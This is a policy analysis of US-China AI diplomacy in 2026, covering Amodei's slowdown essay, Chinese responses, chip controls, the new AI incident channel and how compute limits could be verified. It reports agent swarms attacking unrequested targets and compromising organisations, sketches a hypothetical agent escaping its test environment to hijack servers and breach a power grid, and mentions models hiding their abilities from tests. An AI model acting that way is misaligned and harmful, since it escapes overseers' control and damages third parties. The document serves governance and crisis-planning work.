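Four days after the agencies' accusation, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face that summer had shown what a swarm of agents might do. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an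 extra year or two of work on present models could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said the steps need not follow a strict order.

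Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". But according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, stop smugglers, and restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. If the United States carried out these measures well, he expected its lead to widen significantly over the next three to five years.

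*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the essay, explains that Amodei joins the two because he thinks that, without China's agreement, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. He thinks that if Chinese developers got ahead, they would take the risks that American companies were taking care to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily.

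If American companies were 12 months from some dangerous capability and Chinese companies were 18 months from it, the Americans could spend up to six more months on safety before China overtook them. If tighter chip controls pushed the Chinese date back to 30 months, the Americans could spend up to 18 more months. By this reasoning, someone who wants American companies to be careful has a reason to want the controls too.

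The calculation has two weaknesses. First, Amodei says that the United States can pace its development without losing its lead, but this is true only if the controls delay China by at least as long as the Americans slow down. Second, the calculation assumes that China's progress is largely independent of America's. If Chinese models keep up mainly through distillation, Chinese developers would also slow down when they had no new American models to learn from, and the Americans could wait longer than their lead suggests. If distillation plays only a small part, stopping it would not widen the lead by much.

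### How the essay went down in China

For a Chinese reader, the same reasoning means that China bears the burden of American caution. Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the Global Times said that Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. It also argued that shutting China out would significantly increase the risk of losing control of AI.

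北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper of Beijing's city Party committee, had used nearly the same phrase in its headline the day before. It opened by saying that the essay looked like an appeal against *neijuan* (内卷, "involution"), the Chinese term for competition so intense that it exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. The Chinese government has campaigned against *neijuan* in industries such as electric cars, so Chinese readers already had a familiar and respectable word for what Amodei was proposing. But the commentary treated his proposal as a disguise.

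Some Westerners had read Amodei the same way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used the phrase about an earlier essay in June. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of "agitating for an AI Cold War" and noted that he had just told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

The Global Times also interviewed experts outside the government, whose comments appear in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) and in Qi's report two days later. They made several different objections:

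- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open models. She has long taken part in unofficial talks with Americans about AI and national security, so she is not hostile to cooperation.
- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies become more valuable when they convince people that AI will decide the fate of civilisation. He also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.
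- Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected no company to slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said.

Xiang's objection is too strong. Washington restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it. But the two parts of Amodei's plan do work against each other, since he would seek China's help after the controls had put it further behind. Xiao's objection is partly fair. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips and could not train their models on Claude's outputs. Commercial interest is a poorer explanation for letting in outside evaluators or for a slowdown that would also bind Anthropic.

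Ma's objection is the most damaging for an agreement. He puts the chance of American restraint at close to zero, and in an assurance game each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, accused Americans of the same kind of pessimism. He said the United States always assumes that others will do to it what it would do to them.

A state newspaper chose these experts, so their views are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think about pacing. Other Chinese writers have taken the idea more seriously. A research centre at Fudan University summarised a related proposal from Anthropic, made in June, for a pause that would start only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. The centre understood that both the United States and China would have to take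 part. It examined how Anthropic had built its reputation for safety but did not dismiss the proposal as containment.

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Chinese media had often treated Western warnings sympathetically earlier in the year. One article described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" while discussing an essay in which he warned that the Communist Party could create an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". He was already one of the best-known supporters of chip controls, so his views on China cannot fully explain the reaction in September.

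Anthropic's place in the technology conflict had probably changed. In the spring it gave its Mythos model only to selected users, including the American and British governments, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. A commentator for China-US Focus saw this as a step towards American technological hegemony. In June the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two best models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because of distillation.

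Anthropic had good safety reasons to limit access to Mythos, much as Z.AI did when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. But people in a country without access to a model mainly notice that others have it. Beijing also has some reason to associate Anthropic with the American state. Anthropic's Chhabra had led the American delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI before he told senators in December 2025 that chips were the most significant factor Washington could control.

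### The Security Council and the November sequel

On 23 September, eleven days after the essay, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested beginning with small agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which at least responds to Ma. Roytburg notes that the testing requirements both men favour would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet, so Xiao's suspicion applies to these proposals too.

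Amodei's proposals to the council would be easier for Beijing to accept than those in his essay. In the essay, China joins after the democracies have settled matters among themselves. China could help write the proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons from the start, and could sign it without conceding anything about chips.

Amodei (2026) kept the combination that had annoyed Chinese readers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, he described his third step as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for arranging a hotline with Beijing to report incidents, but most of his new proposals were for American legislation. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei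 would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks nobody can currently meet the condition.

In the sequel Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This gave Chinese sceptics an example, which they had lacked in September, of an American company slowing down before anyone else did. But the sacrifice was modest. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

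### The same suspicion in Washington

Americans have similar doubts about Chinese safety proposals. Roytburg reports that when Xi visited the White House in September, he spoke of keeping AI under human control, and that looser chip controls were among his main requests. A suspicious American who remembers the Geneva talks and TC260's listing of chip restrictions as a safety risk would conclude that Beijing talks about safety because it wants chips.

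Others fear that any talk of slowing down helps whoever is behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Within a week, some commentators had called the plan a gift to China and others had called it a plot against China. The first group focused on the American slowdown, which by itself would help China catch up, and the second on the tighter controls, which by themselves would hold China back. The combined effect depends on which delay is longer, and that is hard to judge without knowing how long American companies would actually wait.

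Amodei and Xi each tied AI safety to a demand their side was already making for other reasons. Beijing has objected to the chip controls since 2022, and Anthropic was lobbying for them well before Amodei called for a slowdown. Both men would presumably have made these demands even if they had no fear of losing control of AI, so the demands cannot show that either man's concern about safety is insincere. What each would give up for safety is better evidence of his sincerity. Xi has not said China would accept limits on AI while the controls remain, and Amodei has not offered to relax the controls in return for limits he could verify.

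### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the chip controls point to the size of the American lead in computing power. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have far more of it. The Decoder reports the paper's estimate that Huawei's chips would have 4% of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If these figures are about right, Chinese companies cannot soon replace the chips that the controls deny them, and Washington can be patient.

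Extra time makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety work. Amodei himself says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, four years after the chip controls began. Trump and Johnson want to keep the American lead without slowing down. If they get their way, the controls will widen that lead without making development more careful, which is roughly what Ma predicted.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that the controls may also speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and build supply chains that future controls cannot affect. Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If that happens within a few years, as Anthropic expects, China will not have caught up in time and the controls will have worked. If it takes more than a decade, Washington may have used up its influence too early.

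A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. The most recent Chinese documents give little sign that Chinese leaders believe a decisive moment is near, but their calculation could change if they came to share Amodei's view of what a lead would mean.

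### Do they give leverage?

A restriction gives leverage only if the other side can do something to get it lifted. "Holding the line" on chips may gain time, but it gives Beijing no reason to agree to safety measures, because China would face the same controls either way.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a conditional threat instead. It argues that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to give up the threat in return for a deal that slows both countries. This would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would carry out the threat and that it would stop once China complied. The second is harder to believe after four years in which the rules changed repeatedly, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. China can also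 retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports.

Chip controls change how sure each country must be that the other will show restraint. A larger lead would protect the United States if China cheated, so Washington could agree to slow down with weaker evidence of China's good faith. But a joint slowdown is worth less to China the further behind it is when the slowdown begins. In the earlier numerical example, each side had to be more than 67% sure of the other's restraint. If Beijing valued joint restraint at 3.5 instead of 4, it would need to be more than 80% sure, and at 3 no degree of confidence would be enough.

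This is a serious problem for limits on development, which would keep the two countries in their current positions, but a much smaller one for weaker forms of coordination. China does not need equal computing power to warn Washington about an escaped model or to compare testing methods. The two governments began to discuss such steps in September, two weeks after the distillation accusations. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, thought at the time that the presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials room to work.

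An agreement to limit development would probably have to cover chips. Americans usually object that nobody can take a chip back once it is in China, but a data centre in Malaysia that rents computing power to a Chinese customer can cut off access the same day. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals, so Washington could in principle grant licences to Chinese developers who accept outside testing and withdraw them from any who stop. Chinese companies would then gain computing power in return for restraint and could lose it if they cheated. Neither government has proposed this, and Beijing might well refuse to let its leading companies depend on computing power that an American official can cut off.

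## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva meeting. They held one session in New York, led by the officials who were already negotiating tariffs. Days later their presidents agreed to set up an incident channel. By early December neither government had published any rules for using it.

### From Beijing to New York

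Anthropic's Mythos model did much to revive American interest. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May because the model had alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi then agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry discussed the plan at a briefing on 19 May (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok 2026) reports that the presidents did not formalise the idea.

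Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who would lead the talks, spent the summer describing China mainly as a rival. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before the first session, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He may also have feared an accident, but Chinese officials had heard much more from him about the race.

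In July Bessent held a video call with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier for trade, who complained about new American trade restrictions. It is unclear whether they also discussed AI. The same month Reuters reported that AI talks would take place in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

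Bessent and He met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The agenda covered AI, tariffs, a new trade board and an investment board. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

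Chinese officials disclosed less, and state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Four days later the commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, but did not mention the American proposal, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Bessent and He were their countries' lead officials for AI.

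### One agreement in two versions

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on 25 September, the White House published a formal AI agreement in a fact sheet, which is quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but it was written on the afternoon of 25 September, before the fact sheet came out.

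| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
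| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

The two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording. This is an improvement on the 2024 Geneva talks, after which each government published its own complaints.

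The difference in terms matters little for now. The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so "SI incident" and "AI incident" should mean the same thing. But Beijing has not adopted the term, whatever Xi may have said in private. Its account of the presidents' November meeting uses 超级智能 ("super intelligence") for Trump's remarks and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") for Xi's. A later American administration that used "super intelligence" in its usual sense could argue that the channel did not cover ordinary models.

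Neither government promised to limit, test or delay anything, and neither version of the agreement sets a standard that a model must meet. Reports of "minimum guardrails" for AI therefore go beyond what the two governments have announced.

The agreement was probably possible because it was modest. Trump, who had just written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", could accept a dialogue and a telephone line because they restrict no company. Xi had called for human control of AI the same day and could present both as steps towards it. The agreement does not show that either man has moved towards the other's view. The Straits Times reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

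Each government attached a condition afterwards. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned the central role of the United Nations on 28 September before saying that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI. These conditions need not interfere with a two-country warning line, but they would matter if the dialogue turned to common rules, because Beijing would want to take the rules to the UN and Washington would not.

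### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quoted phrase is close to Xi's language on human control and differs from a position of leaving AI exactly where it is.

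After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account, which 第一财经 carried from state television, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It does not mention military AI.

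| | Bessent | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in major military actions | The presidents agreed to this | Absent |
| Exchange of testing practice | He expected it before the meeting, but did not report it afterwards | Absent |
| Coordination against AI safety risks | A purpose of the dialogue, according to his speech before the meeting | Xi called for it |
| AI under human control | He expected an exchange of practice on this | Xi called for it |
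| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Part of the planned dialogue | Trump called for it |

The military commitment appears only in the American account. The Chinese account includes the general call for human control of AI, but as something Xi said the two countries should do. AI is not on its separate list of what the two presidents agreed on, which includes an action plan for "constructive strategic stability".

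Leaving something out of an official account does not necessarily mean denying it. Beijing's first account of the 2024 Lima meeting, for example, left out two sentences on AI that its fuller account included a few hours later. The presidents may well have said something close to what Bessent described. But Lima produced a sentence that both governments published, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on one official's memory of a conversation. Chinese officers therefore have no written text to consult about what it requires of them.

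The understanding would be an advance on Lima if both governments confirmed it, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also need clearer wording, since Bessent described it in ways that do not mean the same thing. If a commander ordered a hundred drones to patrol the Taiwan Strait and choose their own targets, a human would have launched the operation, which would satisfy Bessent's statement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But if one of the drones then decided by itself to sink a ship, it would have made a military decision without a human, which his broader phrase rules out. A ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles would also breach the broader phrase if they use AI, though neither navy is likely to switch them off.

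### Was there a second session?

Neither government appears to have announced the session due in November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on the Chinese news site 财新 on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month and reported no meeting. Bessent and He were both in Shenzhen, and He sat in on the presidents' talks, so the two may have discussed AI there. The governments could later count such a discussion as the promised exchange.

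From the start, outsiders had trouble learning the dialogue's schedule. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily (北京日报). A missed date does not prove that either side lost interest, since both delegations were also trying to finish a tariff agreement and failed to do so. Trump and Xi had not met again by early December. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

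### What an incident channel needs

Setting up an incident channel mostly requires two governments to make decisions in advance, which is harder than providing the equipment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a US-China channel would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks that with these in place, it could help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

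The September agreement includes none of the three. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

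The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that threaten national security, but by November he was talking about serious incidents involving a country's own models. The first definition would include a criminal gang's use of a stolen model against a bank, but might leave out a model that escaped and did no damage. The second would include the escape but might leave out the gang. A low threshold would fill the channel with trivial alerts that officials stop reading, while a high one would have them spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether the incident qualifies.

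Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning, which is weaker than saying that it must. A government would often rather stay silent, because a warning reveals that one of its companies has lost control of a model and may reveal what the model can do. A duty to warn would at least give officials who favour disclosure a rule to cite.

Another gap in the plan is the private sector, which Manoj Harjani of the Singapore research school RSIS told Lim and Kok was missing. Companies will usually learn of an escape before their governments do, so Washington will usually need a company to alert it before it can pass on a warning.

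### An escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes its test environment, takes over rented servers in Singapore, and breaks into the network of a power company in southern China. The 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did much of this.

The American company may not be the first to notice the intrusion. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July and the company discovered this only later. If engineers at the Chinese power company notice the intrusion first, Beijing will start investigating an attack before anyone in Washington knows it happened.

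Chinese investigators can trace the intrusion to Singapore and may recognise behaviour typical of a particular American model. That leaves at least three explanations: the model escaped, criminals are using it, or American intelligence is behind the attack. The company's records would probably show which is right, but they are in the United States and contain trade secrets, and Beijing might suspect that somebody had altered them. Experts at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy worry about this kind of case, in which one country takes an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

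A useful warning would identify the model, when it escaped, which addresses it was using, whether it was still running, and how to recognise and block it. Some of this information would later help China defend itself against American hackers, so US intelligence agencies would probably want to delay the warning or cut it down.

The timing of the warning is evidence in itself. A government that was attacking a power grid would rarely tell the victim about it before the victim noticed. Suppose that Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. It also believes that Washington would send an early warning in 60% of accidents but in only 10% of deliberate attacks, as a trick. These numbers are invented. If an early warning comes, the chance of a deliberate attack falls from 30% to about 7%:

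(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

But if no warning comes, the chance rises to 49%, because Beijing would have expected to hear about an accident. So a channel that usually works makes silence look suspicious, even when Washington is silent only because the company has not noticed anything. If Beijing expected a warning in 20% of accidents, silence would raise its estimate only to about 33%, but an early warning would lower it only to 18%. The channel is most reassuring when both governments use it reliably, which requires companies to watch their models closely and report quickly.

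In reply, somebody in Beijing has to, at a minimum, acknowledge the message, say whether the intruder is active on Chinese networks, and ask for any missing information. Chinese officials would also have to reach the people who might otherwise retaliate, such as the military's hackers. The American company can shut down any copy of the agent on its own machines, but it would need help from Singapore to shut down a copy on hijacked servers there, so the channel may need a way to bring in third countries.

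The example is harder with the countries reversed, because if the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, anyone in the world could have launched it. The developer would have no records of the attack and no way to shut the agent down, and Beijing might first hear of the attack from Washington. China could still help by explaining how the model behaves and where its safeguards fail, but Washington would have to accept that the lack of an early Chinese warning meant very little.

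### The nuclear hotline and unanswered calls

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in translation. The hotline began as a teleprinter link for written messages, not the red telephone of popular imagination, and its operators tested it every hour.

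The hotline did not need to define an incident because it connected two leaders who each controlled their country's weapons. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to try to make the weapon harmless if it was its own. The AI channel has no comparable threshold, duty to warn or duty to act. The two countries reached the 1971 agreement eight years after setting up the hotline, when they had already spent years negotiating over nuclear weapons.

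China has a poor record with crisis hotlines. The two countries agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998. The next year, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to return his calls. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

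The equipment worked each time. Chinese officials below the top leadership generally cannot discuss a crisis until the leaders have taken a position, and refusing a call is also a way to protest. Some Chinese strategists object on principle that crisis lines let American forces operate close to China with less fear of the consequences. This objection is weaker for a crisis line about escaped AI agents, because they also endanger the country that built them.

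An AI agent could do a lot of damage in the hours that Chinese officials took to answer in 2001. The remedy is probably to let technical staff on each side exchange facts, such as addresses to block, without waiting for political permission. Engineers at national cybersecurity emergency centres already do this with many foreign counterparts. Political leaders could then use a separate line to discuss blame. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and routine technical exchanges would build that habit.

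The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese foreign ministry lists this separately from the AI channel. If an AI system on a warship malfunctioned, officers would presumably use the military line and Bessent's staff would use the AI channel, so the governments will have to make sure that the accounts given over the two are consistent.

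### Trade officials in charge

Bessent and He are practical choices to lead the dialogue. Both can speak to their presidents, and the New York session was part of their teams' eighth round of trade talks. The officials who met in Geneva worked more closely on AI but never held a second meeting. Trade negotiators also know how to write down who will do what by when, which the incident channel badly needs.

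Frequent summits give the two teams deadlines. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports the November speech in which Bessent said the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. But AI has to share attention with other issues at each meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry listed eight outcomes in September, with the AI agreement seventh and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo eighth.

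Neither Bessent nor He is an expert on AI, however, and the specialists who can test frontier models work for other bodies in both countries. The two men also negotiate every couple of months, while an emergency channel needs staff who can respond at any hour. They could settle the terms and then hand the channel over to specialists, but they have not said they will.

Linking AI to trade could also make cooperation on safety depend on tariff disputes. Export controls are an obvious subject for the same negotiators, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how those controls relate to the dialogue among the unsettled questions, along with open-source models and China's access to American models. An official responsible for both trade and AI safety can exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. That might produce an agreement that AI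 specialists could not have reached, or it might lead one government to withhold cooperation on safety until it gets a trade concession, for example on soybeans.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the 2024 AI talks with its approach to past climate talks, which were both a technical discussion and a pillar of the wider relationship. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 because the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in the same conversation in which he asked for coordination on AI. If relations broke down over the island, Beijing might well suspend the AI dialogue just when the risk of misreading an AI incident was highest. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep the channel open even when other talks stop.

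### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters mostly make modest claims. Sun thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises, and considers it feasible because the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would start with narrow matters such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and communication about incidents.

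A joint exercise would be an easy next step. Officials could run through the escaped-agent example in an afternoon and would find out whether anyone on the other side could answer a technical question. Neither side would have to reveal a real weakness.

George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group called the New York meeting a success because both sides promised to continue, and he thinks other countries may copy the notification mechanism. The November session was the first test of that promise, and the governments have not shown that they kept it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the Washington summit but valued working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

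Harjani agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two countries will use it well. He also expects it to do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. He is probably right about competition, because in terms of the assurance game, a warning line does not make either government much surer that the other will hold back from racing. It can only make a particular accident less dangerous. Over several years, though, a record of prompt and honest warnings would give each government some evidence that the other keeps its word, and both have very little such evidence now.

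Abiri calls a channel a good first step but says it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices would be a start on that, but the testers themselves would need to take part, and neither government has said publicly that it would send them.

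## How an agreement could be checked

A limit on frontier AI would need verification, because a country that complied while its rival cheated could fall behind before it noticed the cheating. Neither government has to prove anything to use an incident channel.

Suppose the two countries agree that no developer may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs, until testers from both have approved it. Developers have to declare their data centres and their training runs. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, a developer could cheat on a rule like this in four ways:

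- It could lie about a declared run, for instance by reporting half the true size.
- It could truthfully declare a run that breaks the rule and hope that nobody notices.
- It could use a declared data centre for an extra run that it keeps secret.
- It could use a data centre that it never declared.

A party that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is least likely to be detected, so one weak check can make the others ineffective. The table compares the main methods.

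| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and chip counts | Gaps between declarations and sales or factory records | Chips whose sale left no trace | The size and location of a country's computing power |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is doing | Little beyond what is visible from space |
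| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The difference between AI and other heavy computing | Data about the grid |
| Inspections | Secret rooms and missing chips | Sites that nobody suspects | Hardware, layout and security arrangements |
| Records from chips, network equipment or sensors | Secret work on declared chips | Undeclared chips | Code, data and model weights, unless the equipment limits what leaves the building |
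| Tests of models on agreed tasks | Dangerous abilities in a declared model | Secret models, and models that hide their abilities | Testing methods, and answers that a rival could train on |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any secret project with enough staff | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the staff know |

### A run of 10^26 operations

Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip in this research, sustains roughly 4 x 10^14 operations a second in training. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips alone cost nearly $900 million.

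They also need about 29 megawatts of power, as much as about 24,000 American homes. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites start to miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out on a building no bigger than a supermarket. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

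A run of this size is hard to hide, but a determined government might manage it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An aluminium smelter also draws a large, steady load, so its electricity use could hide that of a data centre next door. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even at a known computing site, inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. Satellites and electricity records can help inspectors decide where to look, but someone then has to go inside to check.

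Counting chips is another way to find a hidden site. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The run in the example needs only 3% of those, so chip counts cannot yet rule it out.

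New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the memory they need. To track chips made in China, however, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, some of which are targets of American export controls.

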